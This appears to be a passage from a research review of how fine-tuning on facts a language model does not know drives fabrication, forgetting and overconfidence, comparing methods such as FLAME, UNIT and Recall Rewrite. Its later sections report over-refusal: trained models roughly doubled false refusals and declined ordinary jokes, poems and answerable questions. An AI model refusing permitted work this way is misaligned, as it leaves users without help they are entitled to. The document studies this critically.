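K and U are the numbers of known and unknown examples that the model has learned, each divided by the size of the dataset. If half the dataset is unknown, learning all of that half should lower accuracy by 8.3 × 0.5, or about 4.2 points. In the experiment, the accuracy of a model trained on such a dataset fell from 43.0% at the early stopping point to 38.8% after 50 passes, also 4.2 points. The match is partly coincidence, because the model had already learned some unknown examples by the early stopping point.

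The losses were much larger for facts the model had known well, and these errors are lost facts rather than fabrications. After training on unknown facts alone, the model's accuracy on HighlyKnown test questions fell from 95.6% at the early stopping point to 55.8% after 50 passes. The accuracy of a model trained on HighlyKnown facts fell only from 98.7% to 98.4%.

Gekhman and colleagues still favoured a behavioural explanation, because the harm spread to kinds of questions absent from the training data. For instance, learning where unfamiliar places are could make the model worse at saying who founded a company. The harm was smaller on these questions, with a coefficient of −3.0 instead of −8.3. Interference could also produce this pattern if the model represents companies and places in partly similar ways.

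They also tried replacing the answers to unknown training questions with "I don't know", again in a dataset where half the questions were unknown. The table shows results after 50 passes, as percentages of all test questions. The figures in the relabelled row are calculated from the model answering 55.6% of the questions and getting 61.8% of those right.

| Training answers for unknown facts | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
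|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 38.8 | 61.2 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 34.4 | 21.2 | 44.4 |

Relabelling prevented about two-thirds of the wrong answers but also lowered correct answers by 4.4 points. It doesn't show which account is correct, because the model both stops practising answers to questions it can't answer and no longer has to store new facts.

### Errors that copy the training answers

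Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, tested the behavioural account more directly. They proposed that a model learns a single "blind guess" for questions it finds unfamiliar:

blind guess = the one distribution of answers that minimises the total loss over all unfamiliar training examples

With SFT, the model's guesses on unfamiliar questions follow the distribution of answers in the unfamiliar training examples. If 40% of the unfamiliar people in a set of biographies were born in Bergen, then about 40% of the model's answers about where other unfamiliar people were born should be Bergen. This differs slightly from Gao's version, in which the guess reflects the model's own beliefs about the particular question.

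Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions from MMLU. In the first model's training set, the correct answers were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In the second's, only the answers to familiar questions were spread evenly, while the answers to unfamiliar questions were half B and half C. Both models favoured the right answer on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model's predictions moved towards an even spread over the four letters, while the second model's moved towards half B and half C.

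The same pattern appeared on TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions. A model trained only on correct answers gave more wrong answers as questions became less familiar. A model trained to answer "I don't know" to the unfamiliar training questions increasingly gave that answer instead. A third model was trained on the same number of "I don't know" answers, but they weren't matched to unfamiliar questions, and it didn't give that answer more often when questions were unfamiliar. A model therefore learns when to say "I don't know" from which training questions have that answer, not just from how many do.

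Both Gao and Goldberg thought reinforcement learning could help, because it can reward a model for declining to answer. Kang and colleagues tried two sets of rewards:

| Reward scheme | Correct | Wrong | Declines to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declining costs as much as an error | +2 | −3 | −3 |
| Declining costs nothing | +2 | −3 | 0 |

In the ten-city example, a guess has an expected reward of 0.1 × 2 − 0.9 × 3 = −2.5. Declining earns −3 under the first scheme and 0 under the second, so the model should guess under the first and decline under the second. Under the second scheme, guessing is worthwhile only if the chance of being right is above 60%. The trained models guessed under the first scheme and declined under the second when questions were unfamiliar.

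These experiments are good evidence that unfamiliar training examples shape a model's answers to unfamiliar questions. Kang and colleagues didn't test paraphrasing, and a multiple-choice letter can't be paraphrased. But a faithful paraphrase doesn't change the facts in the unfamiliar examples, so it shouldn't change the model's blind guess either.

### How much a model loses

Kaplan and colleagues focused on the facts a model forgets during fine-tuning. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on 8,000 known facts and 8,000 unknown ones, then tested it on other facts it had reliably known before training. Accuracy on those facts peaked at 93% in the first pass or two, while the model was learning the question format, then fell to 78% as it learned the unknown facts. When the unknown facts were left out of the training data, accuracy finished at 96%.

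The timing matters because ordinary fine-tuning often makes only a few passes over the data. Yang and colleagues, for example, trained on Dolly for two passes, which may be too few for the model to memorise many unknown facts. The model could still start fabricating, since it could learn to answer every question long before it learns the particular answers.

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B were 11 to 12 points less accurate when their training data included unknown facts than when it contained only known ones. The drop was 18 to 21 points on facts the models had known less reliably.

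The drop in accuracy on old facts also depended on how many new facts the model learned. When Kaplan and colleagues updated only the attention layers, which move information between tokens, the 1.5B model learned 1% of the unknown facts and kept 93% accuracy on the old ones. Updating only the feed-forward layers, which earlier work links to storing facts, led the model to learn 94% of the unknown facts, but its accuracy on the old ones fell to 78%.

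### Behaviour, capacity or interference

Kaplan and colleagues considered three explanations for these losses:

- Behaviour: the model learns to answer without relying on what it knows. They took this to predict similar damage from any unknown facts, whatever the names look like.
- Capacity: the model has limited room, so new facts displace old ones. Damage should be widespread and grow with the number of new facts.
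- Interference: new facts disturb old facts about subjects that the model represents in a similar way. Damage should depend on that similarity.

In one experiment, researchers taught a model which country each invented place is in. Some places had names built from pieces of real ones, such as "Bergadena", from Bergamo and Pasadena, while others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee". The model learned all the new facts in both cases. With a million name-like places, accuracy on real places fell by 39 points from its peak. With random identifiers, the drop was between 0 and 4 points at every dataset size from a thousand to a million.

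Kaplan and colleagues found that replacing the countries with invented names or random codes made little difference. A million name-like places still caused a loss of 38 to 41 points, and a million random identifiers still caused a loss of about 4.

They then made partly random names by replacing one or two pieces of each name-like place's name. The table shows how similar each type of name was to real cities inside the original model, and the loss after training on 10,000 places. Similarity is the cosine between the model's internal vectors, where 1 means they point in the same direction.

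| Names of the new places | Similarity to real cities | Loss on known facts |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Name-like, two pieces replaced | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Name-like, one piece replaced | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Fully name-like | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

This is strong evidence for interference, because the similarities come from before fine-tuning and predict the order of the losses afterwards.

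The evidence against the capacity account is more limited. The experiment shows that lack of room didn't cause these losses, but it can't rule out capacity problems in a model that is close to full. The model tested has 1.5 billion weights and may have been far from its limit. Choosing one of about 200 countries takes less than 8 bits, so a million such facts take less than 8 million bits.

### How new facts disturb old ones

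Kaplan and colleagues explain interference by treating the model as an associative memory, which links each subject's internal vector to an answer. Training on "Bergadena is in Greece" raises the score of Greece for Bergadena. It also raises the score of Greece for other subjects with similar vectors:

change in an answer's score for an old subject = learning rate × answer term × overlap between the new and old subjects

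The answer term is large and positive for the answer being taught. Suppose one training step raises Greece's score for Bergadena by 1. If Milan's vector has an overlap of 0.7 with Bergadena's, Greece's score for Milan rises by 0.7. With an overlap of 0.05, it rises by only 0.05. The model stops placing Milan in Italy once another country's score for Milan overtakes Italy's.

Different new facts push in different directions and partly cancel out, so the typical disturbance grows with a square root:

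typical disturbance ∝ learning rate × √(number of new facts × average squared overlap)

A hundred times as many facts therefore produce ten times the disturbance. Whether the model still gives the right answer depends on the size of the disturbance relative to the lead that answer had before training. This fits the finding that models lose more of the facts they knew less reliably, which presumably had smaller leads.

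The formula doesn't fit all the results if one uses the similarities in the table as the overlaps. For a million random identifiers, the number of facts times the average squared overlap is at least 1,000,000 × 0.45², or about 200,000. For 10,000 name-like places, it can't exceed 10,000, because the overlap is never above 1. The formula therefore predicts more forgetting from the random identifiers, but they caused a loss of at most 4 points, compared with about 10 for the name-like places. One possible reason is that all the vectors share a component, which would raise the measured similarity without causing much interference. Kaplan and colleagues present the formula as qualitative and rely on its ordering of the four types of name, which matches the results.

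### The KL penalty

Kaplan and colleagues reduced the loss from 15 points to about 2 by adding a KL penalty to training. They first trained the model on known facts for one pass, so that it learned the question format, and saved a copy. They then trained it on the full dataset with this loss:

loss = SFT loss + KL(saved copy ‖ current model)

The penalty discourages the model from changing its predictions on the training text. It barely slowed the learning of new facts. The model finished at 93% on them, compared with 95% without the penalty.

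Penalties on changes to the weights worked much less well than the KL penalty. The best alternative, a LoRA adapter, left accuracy on old facts at 83%, compared with 91% for the KL penalty. In the test with 10,000 name-like places, applying the KL penalty to only the 76 tokens that the saved copy ranked most likely worked almost as well as applying it to all of them. Applying it to 76 random tokens did nothing, so the penalty helps by keeping plausible alternatives likely.

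This has a cost that accuracy scores can hide. For a single token, and ignoring a temperature setting that changes the exact figures, the combined loss is lowest halfway between the SFT target and the saved copy's prediction. If that copy gives Røros 0.01, Oslo 0.55 and Bergen 0.30, the new probabilities are:

Røros: (1 + 0.01) / 2 = 0.505

Oslo: (0 + 0.55) / 2 = 0.275

Bergen: (0 + 0.30) / 2 = 0.15

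The model's most likely answer is now right, so an accuracy test that uses greedy decoding would count the fact as learned. But when sampled, the model would still name another town about half the time.

The penalty also helped on more realistic data. Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned the 1.5B model on 15,000 examples from Alpaca, where facts appear inside ordinary instructions and answers. With ordinary SFT, accuracy on known facts finished 7.4 points below the highest value in any run, compared with 1.7 points below it with the penalty (about 17 and 4 of the 229 test questions). Ordinary SFT finished only 2.6 points below the original model. The win rate on AlpacaEval was 50.5% with SFT and 52.3% with the penalty, but this difference could be noise.

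### Whether interference replaces the behavioural account

Kaplan and colleagues' results make interference the best explanation for most of the lost facts in their experiments, but they provide much less evidence about fabrication. Their main tests cover facts that the model knew before training, whereas Kang and colleagues' unfamiliar questions are ones that the original model answered poorly. Both accounts could be right, but about different errors.

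The random identifiers don't fully rule out a behavioural cause for lost facts either. Kaplan and colleagues assume that a habit of guessing would spread whatever the names look like. In Kang and colleagues' version, the habit depends on how familiar a question seems. A model could learn to guess about strings like "Loc_fcfb46ee" and still use its knowledge for Milan, because the two are easy to tell apart. "Bergadena" is harder to distinguish from an ordinary town's name, so guessing might spread further.

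An experiment could separate the explanations by training one model on places with name-like labels and another on places labeled with random identifiers, then asking both about new places that neither had seen. If the model trained on random identifiers retained the facts it already knew but still invented answers about new identifiers, fabrication and the loss of known facts would have different causes.

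*How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) found both errors in small models trained on invented biographies. Early in training, the models learned only how common each birthplace or university was. At that stage they performed about as well as possible without knowing anything about individuals, like the calibrated guesser in the ten-city example. Once they began to learn facts about particular people, they also became overconfident about people they had never seen. Later fine-tuning on new people quickly damaged facts the models had already stored.

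Because of this overconfidence, real models can do worse than the ten-city derivation suggests. A model that gave one arbitrary city a probability of 0.91 and the other nine 0.01 each would still be wrong nine times in ten. But its token probabilities would no longer be calibrated, and its expected loss would be 4.15 nats instead of 2.30.

Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, describe a mechanism that could connect the two accounts. They first taught models about invented people to control which facts the models knew, then fine-tuned them on questions about birth years, death years, university subjects and universities. When all the fine-tuning facts of one type were unknown, accuracy on known facts of that type fell by more than half. The drop was much smaller when the fine-tuning data also included some known facts of that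 type.

After learning unknown facts, the models attended less to the person's name and relied more on the rest of the question. A model that doesn't use the name will give similar answers about everyone, which is close to Kang and colleagues' blind guess. But here this happens even for people the model already had facts about, so guessing this way could make it lose facts as well as fabricate answers. Adding a few known facts near the end of training restored much of the attention to names and reduced the errors.

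### Why the KL penalty is not evidence for rewriting

The KL penalty that Kaplan and colleagues call self-distillation changes the loss and keeps the original text, whereas self-rewriting changes the text and keeps the original loss. The saved copy of the model is also not given the reference answer. The fall from 15 points to 2 is therefore not evidence that rewriting protects known facts.

The interference account gives little reason to expect rewriting to reduce fabrication. The rewritten sentence "Tolvik was born in Røros" links the same person to the same town as the original, so storing it should disturb similar facts about as much. Rewriting might help indirectly by reducing other changes to the model, but it doesn't remove the new fact.

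Rewriting could even make the model lose more of the facts it already knows. Dang and colleagues found that errors spread mainly between questions that share words rather than meanings. The rewrite uses "was born in", which also appears in many sentences about people the model already knows. The original's "first saw the light of day" has less in common with those sentences. This is speculative, because Dang and colleagues varied the wording of reasoning tasks and didn't compare human answers with a model's paraphrases.

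## Removing unknown facts from the training answers

A faithful paraphrase of the Tolvik sentence still contains "Røros". A more direct way to prevent fabrication is to remove facts the model doesn't know from the training answers. One way is to have the model write its own answer without seeing the reference answer. The result uses the model's phrasing and contains only claims the model can produce, so if training on it reduces fabrication, either property could be the reason. Methods that filter the facts but leave the wording to a person or another model help separate the two effects.

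### Four procedures

Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *FLAME*, replaced the human answers to factual prompts with the model's own. They started from a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no fine-tuning, and handled each prompt as follows:

1. Ask a fine-tuned version of the model whether the prompt calls for factual knowledge. If it doesn't, keep the human answer.
2. Otherwise, show the base model five similar prompts with their human answers, as examples of the format.
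3. Sample ten answers to the original prompt and train on those.

Unlike self-rewriting, FLAME never shows the model the reference answer. The model would probably write that Tolvik was born in Oslo or Bergen, so FLAME would replace a true claim the model doesn't know with a false one it tends to make.

Wu, Ni and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning*, kept the human answers but cut the claims that the model found improbable. Their method, UNIT, splits each answer into short claims. At each token, it collects the model's most likely alternatives, and a second model sorts them by meaning. The scores are:

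token score = p(alternatives with the same meaning) / p(alternatives with the same or a contradictory meaning)

claim uncertainty = 1 − product of the claim's token scores

After "Tolvik was born in", the model gives Røros, Oslo and Bergen probabilities of 0.01, 0.55 and 0.30. The token score for Røros is 0.01 / 0.86, or 0.012. If every other token scores 1, the claim's uncertainty is 0.988. Synonyms count in both the numerator and the denominator, so unusual phrasing alone shouldn't make a claim look unknown. Becker and colleagues object that the score still depends on phrasing and position. For example, in "It was in Røros that Tolvik first saw the light of day", the town comes before any sign that the sentence is about a birth.

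UNIT removes the most uncertain quarter of the claims in the dataset, and another language model joins the rest into fluent answers. UNIT removes the same share whether the model being fine-tuned knows nearly all of the claims or hardly any.

Becker and colleagues proposed two more methods. Like FLAME, Evidence Rewrite starts with an answer from the base model, which the model then expands. A checker compares each claim with Wikipedia, and gpt-4o-mini writes a new answer from the supported claims. If the model had given the birthplace as Oslo but Wikipedia gave Røros, the new answer would leave out the birthplace.

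Recall Rewrite starts from the human answer and tests whether the base model can recall each claim. First, gpt-5-mini splits the answer into claims and sets aside those that need no stored knowledge, such as opinions. It writes five questions about each remaining claim, and the base model answers each question twice, at a temperature of 0.5. Then gpt-5-mini judges whether each answer supports the claim, contradicts it or does neither. For Tolvik's birthplace, the results might look like this:

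| Question | First answer | Second answer | Any support? | Any contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where was Agnes Tolvik born? | Oslo | Oslo | no | yes |
| What was the birthplace of the botanist Agnes Tolvik? | Oslo | Bergen | no | yes |
| In which Norwegian town was Agnes Tolvik born? | Bergen | Oslo | no | yes |
| Where did Agnes Tolvik's life begin? | in Norway | Oslo | no | yes |
| Which old mining town, Røros or Kongsberg, was Agnes Tolvik born in? | Røros | Røros | yes | no |

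A claim counts as known if at least two questions get any supporting answers and at most two get any contradicting ones. The claim about Tolvik's birthplace fails both conditions. Only one question gets a supporting answer, and that question gives the answer away. Requiring support from two questions guards against such leaks. The limit of two contradicted questions allows for vague questions that have several right answers.

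A claim can pass this test even if the model has low confidence in it. Suppose Tolvik had been born in Oslo, which is the model's answer 55 times in 100. At a temperature of 0.5, that rate rises to about 77 in 100. If the ten answers were independent, the claim would pass about two-thirds of the time.

Finally, gpt-5-mini removes the unknown claims from the human answer while keeping its structure and style. If too little information is left, it writes a refusal instead. The new biography would give Tolvik's nationality and field but not her birthplace.

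| Method | Source of the facts | Claims it removes | Who writes the final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAME | the base model | none | the base model |
| UNIT | the human answer | the most uncertain quarter | another model |
| Evidence Rewrite | the base model | those Wikipedia doesn't support | gpt-4o-mini |
| Recall Rewrite | the human answer | those the base model can't recall | gpt-5-mini |

Recall Rewrite changes little besides the facts. In Becker and colleagues' dataset of 3,467 answers, 302 became refusals. Among the rest, the median rewrite kept 97% of the original's characters, and 1,127 answers lost no claims. The method therefore matches the facts to what the model knows without putting the answers in the model's own words.

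### Results for FLAME and UNIT

An early experiment by Lin and colleagues changed little besides the facts in the training answers. The base model Llama-2 7B wrote two sets of biographies of the same 500 people, one from memory and one with retrieved passages in its prompt. On a separate set of 183 people, retrieval raised the share of the model's claims that were correct from 39.1% to 55.4%. But fine-tuning on the biographies written with retrieval produced a less accurate model (35.7% of claims correct) than fine-tuning on those written from memory (37.9%).

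This is similar to self-rewriting, in which a model also writes with outside facts in its prompt. Even though the model wrote the text, those facts were not better training material than the model's own facts. But the difference is small, and the passages may also have influenced the wording.

The gap was much larger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on pairs of answers and makes the preferred one more likely relative to the other. Accuracy fell to 23.5% when the preferred answers came from retrieval and the rejected ones from memory. It rose to 41.6% when both came from memory and the more accurate one was preferred.

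Lin and colleagues then tested FLAME on Llama-2 70B, using human-written answers from OASST1, a public collection of crowd-sourced conversations. FLAME raised the accuracy of the model's biographies from 44.7% to 49.5%. The average biography had slightly fewer correct claims (19.9 instead of 21.1) and many fewer false ones (19.5 instead of 26.8).

UNIT improved accuracy in all 32 comparisons that Wu and colleagues report, across two models, two tests and eight mixtures of training data. After training on one set of long human-written answers to specialised questions, Llama-3.1-8B's biographies were 71% accurate with UNIT and 50% without it. Qwen2.5-14B's were 54% accurate with UNIT and 50% without it. GPT-4o rated how informative the answers were, ignoring whether they were true. By this measure, UNIT made Llama's answers less informative in every comparison and Qwen's in 5 of 16.

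A second version of UNIT keeps the uncertain claims and lists them in a note after the answer. It would leave "Røros" in the biography and add that the model is not sure about the birthplace. After this training, models were only slightly better than chance at flagging their own false claims. Their balanced accuracy, the average of the share of false claims flagged and the share of true claims left unflagged, was at most about 55%, compared with 50% for chance. UNIT's uncertainty score is itself only a rough guide to which claims are false, since its balanced accuracy rarely exceeded 65% even with the best possible cut-off.

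Adding obscure facts to training answers can be harmful even when the aim is to correct errors. In *Improving Model Factuality with Fine-grained Critique-based Evaluator* (2024), correcting false claims worked better when the corrections used only common facts than when they could also introduce lesser-known ones.

### The four methods on the same data

Becker and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on the human-written OASST1 answers and on the output of each method. They tested the models on writing biographies of 500 people with Wikipedia pages, and on WildHalu questions about real-world subjects such as places, products and software. The main measure, FActScore, is the average percentage of correct claims per answer, with a refusal counted as 100% correct.

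| Training answers | FActScore, biographies | Biographies refused | Correct claims in biographies | FActScore, WildHalu |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 34.1 | 4 | 5,061 | 74.4 |
| FLAME | 33.4 | 6 | 5,066 | 74.4 |
| UNIT | 43.1 | 3 | 5,043 | 79.4 |
| Evidence Rewrite | 39.9 | 6 | 3,663 | 78.3 |
| Recall Rewrite | 76.4 | 252 | 2,561 | 84.1 |

FLAME did no better than ordinary SFT, so training on the model's own text was not enough to reduce fabrication. Lin and colleagues' gain may depend on model size. A 4-billion-parameter model presumably stores fewer facts than a 70-billion-parameter one, so its answers contain more false claims, which training then reinforces. Evidence Rewrite, which removes unsupported claims from the model's answers, did better than FLAME. Part of its advantage came from having the model expand its answers first, and without that step the method scored 36.7.

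UNIT's result is the easiest to interpret, because the model refused almost nothing and made almost as many correct claims as it did after ordinary SFT. Going by the reported percentages, its false claims fell from about 9,000 to about 6,100. However, another model had rewritten UNIT's training answers, so their wording changed as well as their facts.

### How refusals affect the score

Recall Rewrite's score of 76.4 depends heavily on how FActScore treats refusals. The score is made up of two parts:

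FActScore = share refused × 100 + share answered × average score of the answers

Recall Rewrite: 76.4 = 0.504 × 100 + 0.496 × 52.4

Ordinary SFT: 34.1 = 0.008 × 100 + 0.992 × 33.6

Among the biographies that each model answered, the average share of correct claims is therefore about 52% for the model trained with Recall Rewrite and 34% for the SFT model. But the Recall Rewrite model answered only 248, which were probably the easier ones. On those same 248 people, 49% of the SFT model's claims were correct, compared with roughly 22% on the other people it wrote about.

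For the same 248 people, Recall Rewrite's biographies averaged 10.3 correct claims and 8.0 false ones, while SFT's averaged 14.7 and 15.6. Recall Rewrite's claims were therefore 56% correct and SFT's 49%, a much smaller gap than the 42-point difference in FActScore. Nearly all of that difference comes from refusals, since the SFT model would have scored about 74 if it had also refused to write about the 252 people Recall Rewrite refused.

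Most of these refusals were useful. The SFT model wrote 248 of the 252 biographies that the other model refused to write, and fewer than 40% of the claims were true in 224 of those. It described Maja Jager, a Danish archer, as a Swedish singer who had won a television contest, when declining to answer would have been more honest. But a model that refused every request would score 100 on FActScore, so a higher score doesn't show whether a model has become better at writing biographies or only at declining to write them.

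Recall Rewrite had a similar but smaller effect on a second base model, OLMo 3 7B. The model's score rose from 35.2 to 56.6, with 120 refusals, and its average on the biographies it answered rose from about 35% to 43%.

### Varying only the share of known claims

In a more controlled test, Becker and colleagues used the same prompts each time, with 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. They varied only which claims requiring stored knowledge stayed in the answers: known ones, unknown ones, or equal numbers of both. The averages for answered biographies are calculated from the reported scores.

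| Known share of these claims | FActScore, biographies | Biographies refused | Average of answered biographies | Correct claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 69.9 | 214 | 47% | 2,679 |
| 50% | 38.7 | 13 | 37% | 4,268 |
| 0% | 38.4 | 4 | 38% | 3,680 |

Training on answers with only known claims clearly helped, but making half of the claims known was no better than making none known. The improvement was also uneven on WildHalu, where the scores were 86.1 with only known claims, 80.4 with half known and 79.5 with none known. Shorter training answers can't explain the advantage of using only known claims, because those answers contained the most claims, 16.5 on average compared with 13.8 and 12.6 in the other two sets.

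All three models trained on the same number of refusals, but only the first learned to refuse often. This fits Kang and colleagues' finding that a model learns when to say "I don't know" from which questions have that answer in training. When all the other answers contain only claims the model knows, a refusal is a good sign that the model lacks knowledge. That link is weaker when the other answers also contain unknown claims, because training then includes many examples of stating things the model doesn't know.

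The experiment has no condition between 50% and 100%, so it doesn't show how much cleaning is enough. It also covers only one model and one dataset. In another set of runs, Becker and colleagues changed the rule for counting a claim as known and held the number of training refusals at 100. Those runs suggest a more gradual effect.

| Rule for counting a claim as known | Claims kept | Biographies refused | FActScore | Average of answered biographies |
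|---|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on contradictions | 84.7% | 38 | 42.9 | 38% |
| One supported question is enough | 83.2% | 34 | 45.3 | 41% |
| Standard rule | 79.4% | 66 | 49.7 | 42% |
| No contradictions allowed | 62.3% | 40 | 49.3 | 45% |
| Three questions, each supported by both answers | 53.6% | 65 | 53.2 | 46% |

The stricter the rule, the more accurate the answered biographies were. Refusals explain less of this pattern, since every model answered at least 434 of the 500 requests. The two strictest rules also shortened the training answers, which may have contributed. With the standard rule, reducing the training refusals from 302 to 100 lowered the FActScore from 76.4 to 49.7, which is further evidence that the headline result depends heavily on refusals.

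### Lost information and false refusals

Recall Rewrite roughly halved the number of correct claims in the biographies, from 5,061 to 2,561, and reduced the number on WildHalu from 8,059 to 6,157. A model can refuse often without losing this many correct claims. The official Qwen3-4B-Instruct model, which has had far more training, refused to write 243 biographies but still stated 6,100 correct claims.

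The model also refused some questions that it could probably have answered. Of its 55 refusals on WildHalu, 8 were about subjects on which at least 70% of the SFT model's claims were correct. The SFT model made 21 claims about one of these subjects, the anti-clotting drug Lovenox, and all of them were correct.

UnknownBench tests refusals more directly by mixing answerable questions with ones that involve invented things or false premises. The rates given here for answerable questions are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

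| Part of UnknownBench | Unanswerable questions refused: SFT | Unanswerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite | Answerable questions refused: SFT | Answerable questions refused: Recall Rewrite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| False premises | 57% | 64% | 12% | 23% |
| Invented concepts | 44% | 66% | 12% | 27% |
| Ordinary questions with nouns replaced | 51% | 79% | 24% | 47% |

Recall Rewrite made the model refuse more of both kinds of question, and false refusals roughly doubled. Overall accuracy changed by less than 4 points on each part. Some of the "false" refusals may be justified, because a question can have an answer that a small model hasn't learned.

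Other refusals were unrelated to missing knowledge. The model refused 30 of the 541 prompts in IFEval, mostly requests for jokes, poems and other creative writing. It probably learned this from faulty rewrites. The rewriter had replaced the answer to "Tell me a funny joke!" with a refusal. It had also replaced seven answers from which the filter had removed nothing. Nearly a third of the training refusals replaced answers that contained code.

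The filter makes mistakes too. About 19% of the claims it removed had too few supporting answers but no contradicting ones. In one case, it tested the claim that Warsaw became the capital of Poland-Lithuania in 1596. The model gave the right year in nine of ten answers but named the wrong city in response to three questions, so the filter removed the claim.

Even when the filter works as intended, it removes correct facts that are worth learning. One human answer correctly put dark matter at about 85% of the matter in the universe. All ten of the base model's answers gave 27%, which is dark matter's share of all mass and energy. Recall Rewrite deleted the claim, so the model couldn't learn the right figure from that answer. Claims that pass the filter are still worded as confidently as they were in the original, and training on familiar facts can make a model overconfident.

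### Human and model-written text with the same filters

Newman and colleagues (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning*, varied the source of the facts and the filter separately. For about 7,200 people, they collected the opening of each person's Wikipedia page and ten biographies that the model wrote from memory. They split these texts into claims and filtered them in two ways:

- The external filter keeps claims that the person's Wikipedia page supports. Claims from the human text pass automatically.
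- The internal filter uses a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the model's internal activations whether a claim is true. The team trained it on other people's biographies, using the external filter's verdicts as labels.

Short biographies tend to be more accurate, so the team kept the same number of claims about each person in every condition. They also tested a random filter, which keeps the model's claims regardless of whether they are true. In every condition, a separate model, Llama 3 8B, joined the claims into a paragraph. These are the results for biographies by Mistral-7B-Instruct, averaged over three runs for each trained model:

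| Source of the facts | Filter | Correct claims | Claims per biography | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | – | 29.6% | 63.1 | 1.2% |
| Human text | external | 54.9% | 10.1 | 26.9% |
| Human text | internal | 66.9% | 10.6 | 32.2% |
| Model's own text | random | 53.4% | 12.5 | 28.5% |
| Model's own text | external | 69.5% | 11.2 | 27.6% |
| Model's own text | internal | 76.6% | 10.5 | 29.3% |

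Training on randomly chosen claims from the model's own text raised accuracy by 24 points, seemingly mostly because the biographies became shorter and refusals more common. It did no better than training on human text. Across three models and three subjects (biographies, plots and medical terms), training on the randomly filtered text did better than training on human text in six cases and worse in three.

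Filtering made a larger and more consistent difference. Compared with random filtering, the internal filter raised scores by 12 points for models trained on the human text and by 23 points for models trained on the model's own text. These models refused at similar rates, so refusals can't explain much of the gain.

The internal filter also beat the external one on the model's own text, although only 85.6% of the claims it kept had support from Wikipedia. Training on less accurate text thus produced a more accurate model. Newman and colleagues attribute this to keeping to what the model believes, but vagueness probably helped as well. Controlling the number of claims doesn't control how much information each one contains, and the claims that the internal filter kept were shorter, averaging 5.8 words compared with 7.0 for the external filter. For the geologist Karl Georg von Raumer, only the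 internal filter accepted "Raumer published books", which is much harder to get wrong than the claim that only the external filter accepted, that he became a professor at the University of Halle. One of the trained model's biographies reads, in full, "Kurt Eberhard came to prominence."

The comparison between sources has another weakness. The team had only one human text per person but ten from the model, so they trained on the human text for ten times as many steps. Fine-tuning does more harm once a model has memorised unknown facts, and the extra repetition may therefore have put the human text at a disadvantage.

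### Reconciling the two studies

The results of the two studies are closer than their conclusions suggest. Newman and colleagues conclude that model-written text is better training material than human text, while Becker and colleagues found no difference. FLAME's training answers are most like the randomly filtered text, since neither method checks the model's claims, and neither kind of text consistently beat human text. Both studies also found that filtering out claims the model didn't seem to know made human text better training material.

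The two studies still disagree after filtering, with the model's own text doing best in one and human text in the other. But Recall Rewrite's lead comes largely from refusals. The difference is small among answered biographies, where the average was about 39% with Evidence Rewrite, 43% with UNIT and 42% with Recall Rewrite when the training data included only 100 refusals. The training also differed, since Newman and colleagues trained chat models on biographies and tested them on more biographies, while Becker and colleagues trained a base model on general conversations.

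Neither study isolates the effect of the model's own wording. Llama 3 8B wrote the final training text in all of Newman and colleagues' conditions, and the human and model-written sources were similar in style, so comparing them mainly tests the effect of their different facts. Recall Rewrite mostly keeps the human wording, and FLAME changes the wording and the facts together.

| | All of the person's facts | Only facts the model can produce |
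|---|---|---|
| Mostly the person's wording | ordinary SFT | Recall Rewrite |
| The model's wording | faithful paraphrase: not tested | FLAME, including false claims |

One could measure the effect of voice by training one copy of a model on human answers and another on faithful paraphrases of them, then comparing how often each fabricates. No published study seems to do this. *Continually Post-training Small Models via Synthetic Self-distillation* (2026) comes closest. It prompts the model to give the answer in its own words with the same final answer and format, but a rewrite could follow that instruction and still add or drop facts. A proper test would compare every claim in the paraphrase with the original and report refusals separately from accuracy.

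## Confidence learned from answers written with the solution in view

A rewrite can teach a model to sound more confident than it should, even if every fact in it is true and familiar to the model. A model solving a hard maths problem without help might try one method, write "wait, that can't be right" and start again. When the prompt includes a worked solution, the same model can skip the false starts, so its rewrite goes straight to the answer. Fine-tuning then trains the model to answer just as confidently, even though the solution that justified this confidence is no longer in the prompt.

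Rewriting doesn't always add certainty. A paraphrase of the Tolvik sentence is no more certain than the original, because the person who wrote the original also knew the answer. An experiment would have to compare rewrites with the original demonstrations to test whether rewriting adds certainty, but most compare them with answers the model wrote unaided.

### The information gap

Putting a solution in a model's prompt can make the model much more likely to solve the problem. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) chose 100 maths problems that a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, could solve only some of the time. The model succeeded in 30% of attempts on its own and in 98% with a correct solution in its prompt.

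In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang and colleagues build their account of overconfidence on the difference between two such rates:

unaided success = P(correct | prompt)

aided success = P(correct | prompt, reference answer)

The unaided rate is the right confidence for a deployed model, because users don't supply the reference answer. But an answer written with the reference in view is written with confidence that fits the aided rate. If a model learned that confidence perfectly, its overconfidence gap on these problems would be 0.98 − 0.30 = 0.68. Its Brier score would be 0.67, compared with 0.21 for a model whose confidence was always 0.30.

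The reference also narrows the range of things the model might write. Zhang and colleagues express this with entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is:

entropy(answer | prompt, reference) = entropy(answer | prompt) − information the reference gives about the answer

The entropy for Tolvik's birthplace is 1.01 nats without the reference and 0.10 with it, counting all the less likely towns as one outcome. Kim and colleagues measured the same effect over whole maths answers, where average entropy per token fell from 0.385 to 0.218. Training on the narrower distribution penalises a model for spreading its probability over several answers, even when it lacks the information to distinguish between them.

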